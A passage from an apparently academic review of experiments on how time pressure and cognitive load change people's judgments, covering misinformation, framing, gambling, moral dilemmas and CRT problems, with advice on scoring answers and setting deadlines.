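| Sensitivity | 1.44 | 1.17 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) |
| Lean towards "true" | −0.39 | −0.34 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) |

The negative numbers in the last row mean that both groups leaned towards "false". Time pressure reduced sensitivity by nearly a fifth but barely changed the lean towards "false". It didn't change the partisan lean either. The estimated effect of a headline's fit with the reader's politics was 0.21 in the control group, and the range for the change under time pressure was −0.08 to 0.08. This is a better test than the one by Bago and colleagues, because the range excludes an increase of more than about 40 percent. The time limit was strong enough to matter, because it made the same people clearly less accurate.

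Time pressure even weakened one bias. People were far more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, but this effect fell from 1.50 to about 1.33 when they had to hurry. Sultan and colleagues suggest that hurrying may interfere with the feeling of ease that makes familiar statements seem true.

In a more recent experiment, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent three headlines a day to 110 people's phones for two weeks, as news outlets published them. GPT-4 had inserted false information into some of the headlines. For a random selection, participants had 7 seconds to read each headline, then unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The time limit raised the average rating of false headlines by 0.22. It also lowered the average rating of true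 headlines by 0.06, though that change could be due to chance. The gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines shrank by about a quarter.

The result resembles that of Bago and colleagues, but the explanation may be different. After the 7 seconds were up, people in this experiment could deliberate freely but could not go back and read what they had missed, so more thought could not reveal a false detail they had not seen. A deadline that covers both reading and answering can likewise limit how much people read as well as how much they deliberate.

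### Gains, losses and gambles

The same difficulty affects the most striking evidence that time pressure increases bias, which concerns framing effects. A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same option lead people to choose differently. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2016) reports experiments in which a student might receive an imaginary $78 and choose between keeping $20 for certain and a gamble with a 26 percent chance of keeping the full $78 and a 74 percent chance of losing it all. In the other version, the certain option read "lose $58", which leaves the same $20. People usually prefer the certain option when it is described as a gain and the gamble when the certain option is described as a loss.

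Guo and colleagues tested 195 students with hypothetical money, then 13 students over four sessions and another 52 students with small real payments. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment with 45 students while tracking their eye movements. The table shows how often people chose the gamble. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures where available.

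| Experiment | Time allowed | Certain option is a "gain" | Certain option is a "loss" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 195 students | No limit | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| | 1 second | 31% | 65% | 34 |
| Guo and colleagues, 13 students | No limit | 54% | 66% | 13 |
| | 1.25 seconds | 49% | 68% | 18 |
| Guo and colleagues, 52 students | 3 seconds | 58% | 62% | 4 |
| | 1 second | 51% | 65% | 14 |
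| Roberts and colleagues, 45 students | No limit | 52% | 64% | 12 |
| | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 |

The gap between the two percentages grew under time pressure in every experiment. If the time limit had only made people choose more randomly, both percentages would have moved towards 50, but in the experiment with 195 students both moved away from it. The instructions in that experiment also differed, with students reading "Maximize your money" when they had no limit and "Respond quickly" when they had one. The two later experiments used the same goal in all conditions and still found a larger framing effect under time pressure.

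The eye movements suggest a mundane explanation for this result, which is that hurried students often chose the option they happened to look at first. Guo and colleagues instead interpret it as a fast, emotional preference that people would correct if they had time. With one second to choose, students decided after a single look on 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent without a limit, and students who looked at only one option nearly always chose it. When the certain option was a "gain", hurried students looked at it first 68 percent of the time, up from 58 percent without a limit. The options were pie charts, and the shade of grey that stood for gains seems to have attracted their attention. When the certain option was a "loss", the limit changed neither where students looked first nor what they chose.

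Roberts and colleagues argue that hurried people search sensibly in the time they have, looking first at whatever seems promising and choosing it if it seems good enough. Their data can't prove that the first look causes the choice, because the students were free to look where they wanted. But this explanation accounts for why the time limit had an effect only for gains, which the idea of an uncorrected emotion does not explain by itself.

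Applying these results to questions that crowdworkers read as text is also risky. An older experiment with a 40-second limit found that time pressure reduced framing effects, and Roberts and colleagues note that time limits have tended to increase the effect in studies with pictures and reduce it in studies with more text. By contrast, *Framing, Fast and Slow* (Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, 2021) compared fast, control and slow conditions among 1,846 participants and found that deliberation made people more consistent across frames. Experimenters therefore can't yet predict with confidence whether a deadline will increase or reduce framing effects when crowdworkers answer written problems.

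The pattern is similar when people face real gains and losses rather than different descriptions of one outcome. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50 percent chance of a larger one, for real money. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. Hurried participants gambled less often when they stood to gain money (61 percent against 67 percent) and more often when they stood to lose it (53 percent against 46 percent).

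These are the directions one would expect if intuition makes people cautious about gains and reckless about losses, but some of the shift could also come from random choice. The four experiments give eight comparisons, one for gains and one for losses in each. In five of the eight, the hurried group's percentage was closer to 50, as it would be if some people had pressed a button at random. Kirchler and colleagues also found more random variation under time pressure. Random choice can't easily explain the American results for losses, though, where gambling rose from 54 to 63 percent.

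Only one of the four experiments had a control condition, with 202 students in each group.

| Percentage choosing the gamble | 7-second limit | Control | 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 59.5 | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| Losses | 45.3 | 45.4 | 39.5 |

For losses, students with a deadline behaved like the control group. The whole difference between the deadline and delay groups came from the delay, which made people more careful. For gains, the deadline and the delay both seemed to reduce gambling by the same amount. Without the control group, the researchers would have concluded that time pressure increases the bias for losses and that timing has no effect for gains, and both conclusions would have been doubtful. A third set of questions, which offered a chance to win €8 or lose some amount, showed no reliable difference between any of the groups. Two smaller experiments that Kirchler and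 colleagues discuss, with a 4-second limit and a control group, found that time pressure made people gamble less over losses.

### Moral judgment and honesty

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can test only whether people judge them differently when they can't deliberate. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody pushes a large stranger into its path. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people refuse to push because of an automatic emotional response, and need controlled thinking to decide that saving five lives justifies pushing. Several small experiments seemed to support this theory. In two of them, with 67 and 80 people, hurried participants were less willing to accept the sacrifice in similarly personal dilemmas.

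In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested whether limiting deliberation changes moral judgments and giving among 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants answered four moral dilemmas, then decided four times how to divide money between themselves and a charity. One experiment compared time pressure with a delay, and another compared cognitive load with no load. Neither manipulation changed people's moral judgments or how much they gave. An earlier pooled analysis of 22 studies had reported that intuition makes women more generous and men more selfish, but Tinghög and colleagues found no sex difference in the effect of either manipulation.

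The test of time pressure was fairly strong. The American and Austrian participants are probably the same people as in two of the samples in the gambling experiments, because the sample sizes match (583 and 320) and the gambling sessions also included moral dilemmas and gifts to charity. If so, the time limit did affect their choices between gambles. About 1,100 people would then have taken part in the time-pressure experiment, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.17 with 80 percent probability.

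The load experiment would have had only about 300 people, so it could not have reliably detected an effect smaller than d = 0.32. That threshold is larger than the effect of memorising dots on accuracy in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, so this null result is much weaker evidence of no effect.

The length of the dilemmas may weaken both tests. The footbridge dilemma takes about 120 words to describe. Nobody can read that in a few seconds, and people who have time to read it can decide while reading. A limit on the answer would then come too late to prevent deliberation. People have much less time to deliberate while reading a choice between two amounts of money.

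Researchers also disagree about whether honesty is intuitive or requires deliberation. Barcelo and Capraro (2019), in *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions*, gave workers on Mechanical Turk a number and a list of 26 payments in cents. Workers had to report their number and received the payment at the reported position in the list. An honest worker with the number 19 earned 16 cents, while one who lied and reported 25 earned 85 cents. A 15-second limit had no effect on how many workers told the truth.

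This is a weak test of whether honesty is intuitive. The limit was equal to the median time workers took without one, so about half of them would have met it anyway. Fifteen seconds is also ample time to decide whether to lie, so the limit may not have restricted that decision. It did make the most profitable lie harder to find, since some workers who would otherwise have found the highest payment in the list settled for a high one near the beginning. It also left a few workers confused about what to report.

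### Preference for people who deliberate

People may also be biased about deliberation itself. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) asked Prolific participants to rate imaginary reasoners from 0 to 10. Some reasoners quickly followed their intuition, while others reflected deeply. Participants preferred the reflective ones even when both were described as equally accurate, for example 95 percent. When participants could win £1 by betting on who would solve a problem, 77 percent chose the accurate reflective reasoner and 22 percent chose the accurate intuitive one.

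The researchers then tested whether this preference required deliberation. They restricted deliberation in four experiments, using a deadline alone in two and a deadline plus a memory task in the other two.

| Participants recruited | Deadline | Memory task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482 | 12 seconds | None | Another group, after at least 20 seconds |
| 479 | 6 seconds | None | Another group, after at least 20 seconds |
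| 240 | 6 seconds | Four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid | The same people's second, unhurried rating |
| 240 | 5.5 seconds | Five crosses in a 4 × 4 grid | The same people's second, unhurried rating |

Participants preferred the deliberate reasoners in every condition, with effects between d = 0.37 and d = 1.72. They took less than half as long to respond as people in an earlier experiment without a time limit, averaging 9.9 seconds instead of 20.6 with the 12-second limit and 5.2 seconds instead of 12.1 with the 6-second limit. The preference evidently doesn't require much deliberation.

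It is less clear that restricting deliberation leaves the preference unchanged. De Neys and Raoelison acknowledge that their evidence for "no change" is relatively weak, and in both experiments with a memory task the preference was smaller in the hurried ratings. In the hardest condition, when the descriptions didn't mention accuracy, deliberate reasoners led by 1.89 points in the hurried ratings and 2.80 points in the unhurried ones, so deliberation seems to have strengthened this bias. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 240 participants in that experiment for missing deadlines or failing the memory task, and those who remained were best able to cope with the load.

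## Choosing questions and scoring answers

A deadline or a memory task can lower accuracy only on questions that people answer better when they think. If everyone knows the answer at once, or nobody can work it out however long they take, even a manipulation that stopped all deliberation would appear to have no effect. The result can also depend on how answers are scored. In one pilot study with crowdworkers, extra time made people right more often about political claims but worsened their scores on a standard measure that takes confidence into account.

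### Questions that leave room for an effect

Perhaps only a few people can solve the bat-and-ball problem with deliberation but not without it. Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2014), in *The unbearable burden of executive load on cognitive reflection*, gave versions of the problem to 93 students in Barcelona, who typed their answers. With nothing to remember, 23 percent got it right. Accuracy was 16 percent among students who were remembering three dots in a column, and 3 percent among those who were remembering four scattered dots. The four dots lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and no load could have lowered it by more than 23, so a much heavier load would have looked hardly more effective (a floor effect). The groups were also small, with correct answers falling from 6 students in 26 with no load to 1 in 30 with four dots.

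The same experiment also had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Another 90 students had to work out the price of a banana when a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. This question has no lure, and 97 to 100 percent of the students in each condition got it right.

Johnson and colleagues included this second question to find out whether the dots merely made it harder to read a problem and type an answer. If so, accuracy should have fallen on both questions. Every experiment of this kind needs a matched question, but this one is a weak match. Even a fairly distracted student can subtract 2 from 2.90, so accuracy on it would fall only if the interference were severe. Besides having no lure, it requires less work than the bat-and-ball problem. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the dots may have made it harder to set up the sum or try out different prices,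 rather than harder to resist "10 cents".

Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem would be a closer match because it has the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem, but its numbers don't split easily. If a memory task lowered accuracy equally on both problems, it would probably be disrupting the arithmetic. If accuracy fell only on the bat-and-ball problem, the lure would more likely be the cause.

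Rewording one problem is an easy way to produce many questions. *Do we debias ourselves?* tested whether people would discover the trick to the bat-and-ball problem for themselves by giving each participant 50 versions of it, along with control problems, in an hour. Such learning would be a problem in an experiment meant to limit deliberation, because people who have discovered the trick no longer need much time to apply it. It is therefore safer to use a few versions of each of several problems than many versions of one.

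A pilot in which one group answers under a deadline and another at its own pace can show which questions time pressure might affect. The pilot sample should resemble the final one, since a question that students can solve with some thought may be too hard for people who never learned the rule it requires. The questions with the largest gap between the groups in a small pilot will usually show a smaller gap in the main experiment, because part of the pilot gap was due to chance.

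### Wrong options other than the lure

Johnson and colleagues' students typed their answers, so they could have given any wrong answer. Nearly all who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong gave the lure (19 of 20 with no load, 30 of 31 with the light load and 27 of 29 with the heavy one), so the load evidently did not make them answer at random.

Many online experiments use multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than typed answers. An answer of "0.05 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, could be a mistake or a slip about units. But if the only options are the right answer and the lure, everyone who guesses wrongly chooses the lure, and the experimenter will mistake these guesses for intuitions.

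In *Effect of response format on cognitive reflection*, Sirota and Juanchich gave 452 Prolific participants a seven-question CRT in one of three formats: typed answers, a choice of two options, or a choice of four. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between formats, which is a little surprising because people who see the options can test each one, for example by checking whether a 5-cent ball fits the stated prices. People chose lures more often in the two-option version than in the others, and Sirota and Juanchich recommend four options. People also finished both multiple-choice versions faster than the typed one, so a time limit chosen for typed answers may not be equally tight for multiple choice, or vice versa.

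### Separating lures from guesses

Isler and Yilmaz's experiment can be used to estimate how much guessing a manipulation adds. Each of their three CRT problems had four options: the right answer, the lure and two other wrong answers. Their other two questions, about the roses and about Claire, had only a right answer and a lure. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind out of five, calculated from the published distributions.

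| | Correct | Lures | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.24 | 2.53 | 0.23 |
| 5-second limit | 1.53 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Remembering five dots | 1.88 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

The 5-second limit replaced 0.52 correct answers with lures and 0.19 with other errors. Remembering five dots reduced correct answers by 0.37 and increased lures by 0.35.

Some of the extra lures under the deadline must be guesses too, since a person who picks an option at random will sometimes hit the lure. Suppose that people who guess on a four-option problem choose each option equally often, and that nobody chooses the two other wrong answers for any other reason. Half of all guesses then land on those two answers, so the number of guesses is twice the number of other errors. Across the three CRT problems, the share of guesses is

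g = 2 × (other errors) / 3.

This gives guessing rates of 16 percent in the control group, 28 percent with the 5-second deadline and 16 percent with the memory task. The deadline added about 13 percentage points of guessing, with a rough 95 percent range of 6 to 19. The range for the memory task is −5 to +6, so the task may have added a little guessing, but clearly less than the deadline did.

Guessing can't be detected on the two-option questions. If people guessed on them as often as on the other three questions, half of those guesses were right and half were the lure. Removing all the guesses from the first two columns gives the following estimates.

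| | Correct, not guessed | Lures, not guessed | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 5-second limit | 1.03 | 2.56 | 1.41 |
| Remembering five dots | 1.59 | 2.60 | 0.81 |

On these figures, the deadline reduced the number of answers that people worked out or knew by 0.94, more than twice the memory task's reduction of 0.38. But about two thirds of the answers lost to the deadline became guesses, and the two manipulations increased lure answers by nearly the same amount (0.30 for the deadline and 0.34 for the memory task). An experimenter who counted only correct answers would think the deadline twice as good at bringing out intuitive answers, when most of the difference may come from guessing.

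The choice of score also affects how many participants an experimenter needs. When the score is the number of correct answers, the memory task needs about four times as many participants as the deadline. For the number of lures, Isler and Yilmaz report a d of 0.35 with the 5-second limit and 0.23 with the five-dot memory task, so the memory task would need only a little over twice as many.

The estimates depend on assumptions that are probably not quite true. Sirota and Juanchich chose the two extra options for each problem because they were the most common wrong answers after the lure in an earlier study, so someone who says that the lily pads cover half the lake on day 36 may have miscalculated rather than guessed. If so, the true share of guesses is lower, particularly in the control group, where people had time to calculate. But people who guess in a hurry may favor the lure. If half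 of them chose it and the rest spread evenly over the other three options, the estimated share of guesses would rise to 42 percent under the deadline and 23 percent in the control group. Guesses that favor the lure this strongly are also hard to distinguish from intuitions, and at some point the difference is a matter of definition.

Matched questions without a lure would give a better estimate, because people who follow intuition will answer them correctly, while those who guess will often be wrong. Isler and Yilmaz's test had no such questions.

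### When extra time helps too little

Progress on questions with a lure also tends to come all at once, which makes them less useful for comparing several time limits than questions where each extra bit of effort improves the answer slightly. Someone halfway to seeing why 10 pence is wrong still answers 10 pence. *Slower is not always better* reports only a weak correlation, among 391 people, between time spent on CRT problems and getting them right.

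Estimation questions seem to offer this. One example is "Does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kilograms?" Many people would start with only a vague sense that whales are very heavy. They might then recall that an elephant weighs around five tonnes and ask whether a blue whale weighs as much as ten elephants, which should make them more confident that the answer is no. Physicists call such rough calculations Fermi estimates.

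Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) used comparisons like this one in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, which tried to record how people's answers change as they think. (Owain Evans is not the Evans who wrote with Stanovich.) They wanted to train algorithms to predict what a person would conclude after long deliberation. Such conclusions are expensive to collect, so the researchers planned to combine a few of them with many cheap, fast answers. For this to work, the fast answers had to help predict the slow ones but differ clearly from them.

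Participants gave the probability that a statement was true. In one task, they judged Fermi comparisons. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, then 60 more seconds to revise it, then another 180, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. In the other task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The time periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and participants could search the web. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. They used mostly volunteers, after failing to find a payment scheme that would keep Mechanical Turk workers both diligent and honest.

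The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often began at 50 percent and became more confident in one direction or the other. Those who were confident after the first period rarely changed their minds. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably not a good test for algorithms, and published an account of what had gone wrong.

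The researchers thought the tasks needed too little work. Many questions were at the ceiling, easy enough for most people to answer with 95 to 100 percent confidence, and others were at the floor, so hard that people stayed between 50 and 55 percent. One published example was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has millions of inhabitants and sees that the angle is more than 100 degrees can tell almost at once that the product is far larger, even though the calculation looks laborious. Another was whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. The actual distance is between 300 and 400 miles, so people have to know it fairly precisely, and three more minutes of thought are unlikely to help.

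The 15-second limit may also have been too long. Isler and Yilmaz's control participants took about 18 seconds per question with no limit, though they answered different questions. Evans and colleagues define a fast judgment only by how long it takes, and they note that it may include some quick analysis. People could also stop early, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might have taken 30 seconds or less.

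A second problem was that the researchers could not tell whether participants who scored well were skilled or lucky. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the data were consistent with the top two thirds being equally accurate on Fermi comparisons. Each question also received few answers, on average fewer than three for each time limit in the Fermi task and fewer than two for the political claims.

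Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more thought or research, and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer, because people will otherwise be reluctant to do the work unless the pay is high. They also suggest practice questions, clearer wording and many more answers per person. They would replace true-or-false questions with ones that allow richer answers, such as a number or a choice among many categories.

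These remedies also suit an experiment on deliberation, except for letting people search the web, because the slow answers then differ from the fast ones in information as well as in thought. An experimenter who wants to isolate deliberation has to give everyone the same information from the start. The public code repository *Predicting Slow Judgments* contains a program that generates new Fermi comparisons. It also contains the questions and answers, so other researchers can look for the questions on which people did improve.

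### Scoring probabilities

Evans and colleagues scored each probability by its squared error. If p is the probability a person gives to a statement, and y is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the score is

(p − y)².

Lower Brier scores are better. Saying 70 percent scores 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. Saying 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a person can get 0.25 without knowing anything. People score best on average by stating their actual chance of being right. If that chance is 65 percent, saying 65 percent gives an expected score of about 0.23. Saying 95 percent gives about 0.32, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time.

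The published results indirectly show how accurate Evans and colleagues' participants were. As a benchmark for their algorithms, the researchers tested a rule that predicts everyone will be certain of the correct answer. The rule's average error is the mean squared distance between people's slow answers and the truth, so it is also the people's own score. It was 0.216 for Fermi comparisons and 0.242 for political claims. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so people with at least six minutes and a search engine barely did better than that on the political claims.

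People knew more than their average scores suggest. If d is the distance between an answer and 50 percent, the squared error is 0.25 + d² − d when the answer is on the right side of 50 percent, and 0.25 + d² + d when it is on the wrong side. The average of d² is the score of another benchmark, a rule which predicts that everyone will say 50 percent, and was 0.137 for the political claims. The average score on those claims was 0.242, so people must have leaned towards the truth by 0.25 + 0.137 − 0.242 = 0.145 on average. This means they gave the correct side an average probability of about 65 percent (67 percent for Fermi comparisons). However, they were overconfident, and moving every answer halfway back towards 50 percent would have improved the average score from 0.242 to about 0.21 on the political claims, and from 0.216 to about 0.20 on the Fermi comparisons.

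Overconfidence can hide the benefit of deliberation altogether, as it did in the pilot study described in Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*. For each task, 250 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions from a set of 500, with four successive time limits per question. The total time allowed rose from 5 to 320 seconds for Fermi comparisons and from 20 to 540 seconds for political claims.

| Percentage correct | Quickest answers | Slowest answers |
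|---|---|---|
| Fermi comparisons | 59 | 79 |
| Political claims | 56 | 65 |

These figures seem to describe the average of several people's answers, which is usually more accurate than one person's, so individuals probably gained less. By this measure, more time still helped in both tasks. Squared error, however, tended to fall with more time for Fermi comparisons, though only among the more accurate workers, and to rise for political claims. With 5 seconds for a Fermi comparison, workers mostly answered 50 percent, and with 320 seconds they mostly answered 0 or 100. Their confidence also rose on the political claims, faster than their accuracy justified.

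An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A person who is right 56 percent of the time and always gives the favored side a 55 percent probability scores about 0.25. If extra time raises the person's accuracy to 65 percent but the stated probability to 95 percent, the score worsens to 0.32 because the overconfidence outweighs the gain in accuracy.

Something similar may have happened in the main study. Evans and colleagues thought the fast and slow answers were too similar, but if confidence again exceeded accuracy, the squared errors would have made them look more similar than they were. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by reporting, for each condition, how often people were on the right side of 50 percent, how far their answers were from 50 percent, and the squared error. The experimenter also needs to decide in advance how to score answers of exactly 50 percent. Counting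 them as wrong would make a deadline seem to greatly reduce accuracy when hurried people had only declined to commit. It is simpler to have people choose "true" or "false" first and then ask how sure they are.

### Scoring numerical estimates

Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025), in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, asked for numbers instead of probabilities, one of the remedies Evans and colleagues had proposed. Ten students answered six questions each, such as how many smartphone users there are in Dhaka. They gave a gut answer within 30 seconds, then had 8 minutes to improve it using a calculator and Google. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers weren't available online. One student guessed 10,000 for Dhaka, found out that millions of people live there, and raised the estimate. True-or-false questions can't measure this kind of gradual improvement, although here it came as much from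 searching as from thinking.

Estimates like these can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so an ordinary average of the errors would depend almost entirely on the few worst ones. Salikutluk and Jäkel therefore scored each answer as log₁₀(estimate / true value). An answer ten times too small scores −1, a perfect answer scores 0, and an answer ten times too large scores 1.

Positive and negative errors cancel out in the average score, so it measures bias. It rose from −1.03 for gut answers to 0.14 for considered ones, which means the students no longer leaned towards numbers that were too small. Ignoring the signs, the average error fell only from 1.56 to 1.46. The students were typically wrong by a factor of about 36 before deliberating and 29 afterwards, and chance could easily produce that difference.

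Part of the trouble was a badly worded question. Salikutluk and Jäkel asked, in German, how many films all winners of the Oscar for Best Actress had appeared in, and some students took this to mean the average per actress. Others overlooked the words "per person" in a question about television. The researchers discovered these misunderstandings because the students were thinking aloud. After the researchers corrected for them and for calculator errors, 62.9 percent of the considered answers were closer to the truth than the gut answers, and the reduction in error was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

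Corrections made after seeing the data deserve some suspicion, especially with only ten people. Still, the misreadings were real, and they nearly hid the effect of eight minutes of work. Crowdworkers don't normally think aloud, so an experimenter who gave them the same questions would have seen some very bad estimates without knowing why. Asking a few people in a pilot to explain their answers would reveal most such problems.

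## Setting and enforcing a time limit

Experimenters should base a deadline on how long people take to answer the same question without one, because a 10-second limit can be tight for one question and generous for another. They also need to give participants a reason to meet the deadline. In two versions of one game, 34 percent of participants given a 10-second limit decided in time when lateness had no consequences, compared with 90 percent when it cost them money.

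### From a request to a cut-off

The mildest form of time pressure is a request to answer quickly, which is all Lawson and colleagues used. It is easy to add to any questionnaire and sets no deadline for participants to miss. But people interpret "quickly" differently, and Heitz (2014) warns in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that people asked to hurry tend to drift back towards their natural pace.

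An on-screen timer gives everyone the same time limit, but many people exceed it if nothing happens when the time runs out. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) had students in 21 laboratories play a game in groups of four. Each player received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the group. Students under time pressure read that they had to decide in less than 10 seconds and saw a timer count down to zero. The software still accepted decisions after that, and 65.9 percent of these students' decisions were late.

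Isler and Yilmaz showed crowdworkers a clock that counted up and offered them £0.20 for following the instructions. The workers met the 10-second limit on 62.6 percent of questions and the 5-second limit on only 30 percent.

Payment enforces a time limit better when people lose most of their possible earnings for missing it. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, used almost the same game as Bouwmeester and colleagues with 935 British residents on Prolific. Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to think for at least 10 seconds. Both groups saw a 15-second on-screen notice that an answer outside the limit would earn them nothing from the task. Participants earned £1.72 on average, of which only £0.50 was guaranteed. This time 90.0 percent of the hurried participants decided within 10 seconds, and 92.7 percent of the others waited long enough.

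Money may not explain the whole improvement, because these participants had also practised with the slider they used to answer. The difficulty of the question matters too. Isler and colleagues then asked about the rules of the game, with the same 10-second limit and penalty. When asked which contribution earns the most for the group, 78.3 percent of hurried participants answered in time, but only 61.6 percent did when asked which earns the most for oneself. The questions were of similar length, so the researchers suspect that the one about oneself is harder.

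High compliance can also mean that the limit was too long to create time pressure. In a similar game in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), 92 percent of the 104 participants given a 5-second limit never missed it. But the median decision in the group without a limit took only 3.6 seconds, so most people would have met the limit without hurrying.

The conditions for payment also matter. If participants receive a bonus for any answer given on time, right or wrong, those who care only about the money have no reason to think. Isler and Yilmaz's bonus may have had this effect, which could explain some of the guessing under their 5-second limit. Sultan and colleagues instead paid only for judgments that were both correct and on time, which gives people a reason to use all the time they have.

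The strictest method is to close the question automatically when time runs out. Nobody can think for longer than the limit, but some questions will go unanswered. De Neys and Raoelison kept the number small by turning the screen yellow 3 seconds before a 12-second deadline and reminding anyone who missed it to be faster. They had to drop only one participant. Of the remaining 3,367 trials, about half of which had a deadline, they dropped only 45, and in another 80 they filled in a single missing rating with the sample average.

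In the moral punishment experiment, people who missed the deadline saw a warning and then repeated the trial. Repeating the trial avoids missing answers, but someone who needs two attempts gets almost twice the intended time, plus the time the warning is on the screen. A new question of the same kind would be better than a repeat.

Another solution is to announce one deadline and close the question a little later. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, used a 5-second limit without a cut-off, and 41 percent of hurried participants missed it. Most of those who missed it were only slightly late, with a median time of 6.4 seconds. Based on the published figures, a cut-off at 5 seconds would have lost 41 percent of the hurried participants' answers, one at 6 seconds about 25 percent, and one at 10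 seconds about 5 percent. If the software also records the time of each answer, the experimenter can decide later how to treat the late ones.

### When the clock starts

If the clock starts when the question appears, slow readers have less time to think than fast readers. Isler and Yilmaz gave everyone two seconds to read each question before the options and the clock appeared. Two seconds make a large difference when the limit is short. For example, if the median answer takes 7 seconds and 30 percent of answers meet a 5-second limit, starting the clock two seconds later would raise that share to about half, provided people kept the same pace.

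Experimenters can also let people read first on a separate, untimed screen, but people can think while they read. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, raise this objection to earlier cooperation experiments, whose participants could decide on the instruction screen before the clock started. The 15-second notice in the 2018 protocol has a similar problem. Isler and colleagues thought it too short for reflection, but participants had already read the rules of the game, and a fast reader would have finished the notice with several seconds left.

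Capraro and Cococcioni put the instructions, the decision and a 10-second clock on one screen. Mechanical Turk workers who had to hurry gave away about 11 percentage points less of their money than those who had to think for at least 30 seconds. But the hurried workers more often failed the questions they were then asked about the rules, and the researchers removed everyone who failed. This left 355 hurried workers and 482 others, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. A time limit that includes reading the instructions can affect who understands the task as well as how much they think about it.

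A compromise is to set separate time limits for reading and answering. In a pretest for *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* (2024), 19 students took an average of 5.2 seconds to read and understand the prices in a version of the bat-and-ball problem without its final question. They then took 1.6 seconds to read "How much does one ball cost?" and choose one of two answers. The main experiment allowed 6 seconds for the prices and 1 second for the question and answer. Participants therefore had time to read the prices but hardly any to calculate after seeing the question, though anyone who guessed the question could have started calculating earlier.

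### Practice and the comparison group

People who have never used the answer screen will spend part of the time limit working out how to respond. De Neys and Raoelison gave participants two practice trials with invented examples. Practice questions should have the same layout and deadline as the real ones but no lure, so that participants don't discover the trick beforehand.

The comparison group should do the same practice and have the same chance to earn money. If only the hurried group can win a bonus, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the pay. The clock itself is less of a worry, because Isler and Yilmaz's delay groups also watched a clock count up and scored about the same as the control group, which had no clock. The clock may still have done some harm that the extra time made up for.

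A control group also needs neutral instructions about pace. In the moral punishment experiment, participants without a time limit received instructions to deliberate carefully, which makes them a slow group rather than a control group.

Using different people for the timed and untimed conditions is safer, because deadlines can make people hurry on untimed questions too. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014) reports an experiment with decisions that take about half a second. People averaged 602 milliseconds in sessions without deadlines, but 548 milliseconds in untimed blocks at the start of sessions that also had deadlines, so putting the untimed questions first did not prevent the problem. If crowdworkers react the same way, comparing the same people with and without a deadline will understate the deadline's harm.

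### Choosing the length from pilot times

Heitz advises experimenters to measure the average and the spread of response times in an untimed version of the task before choosing a deadline. People will guess if the limit is too short, and a limit that is too long will have little or no effect.

De Neys and Raoelison set a deadline of 12 seconds, the first quartile of the response times in their untimed experiment. The standard deviation of those times (23.2 seconds) was larger than the average (20.6 seconds), which suggests that a few people took extremely long, perhaps because they left the screen and came back. Such cases raise the average but hardly affect the first quartile. Nearly everyone in the timed group met the deadline, although three quarters of the untimed answers had taken longer.

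Response time includes time spent reading, which experimenters can measure by asking a separate pilot group to read each question and pick an option at random. *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks* (2023) set a 7-second limit because 28 people in a pilot took 6.77 seconds on average to do this. *Adieu Bias* also based its 3-second limit on a pretest of how long people need to read a problem and click on an answer.

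A limit equal to the average reading time leaves a typical person no time to think and slow readers too little time to finish reading. Reading times in the 28-person pilot had a standard deviation of 2.38 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about 46 percent of people would still have been reading after 7 seconds. Slow readers can read faster under pressure, but some will answer before they finish reading the question.

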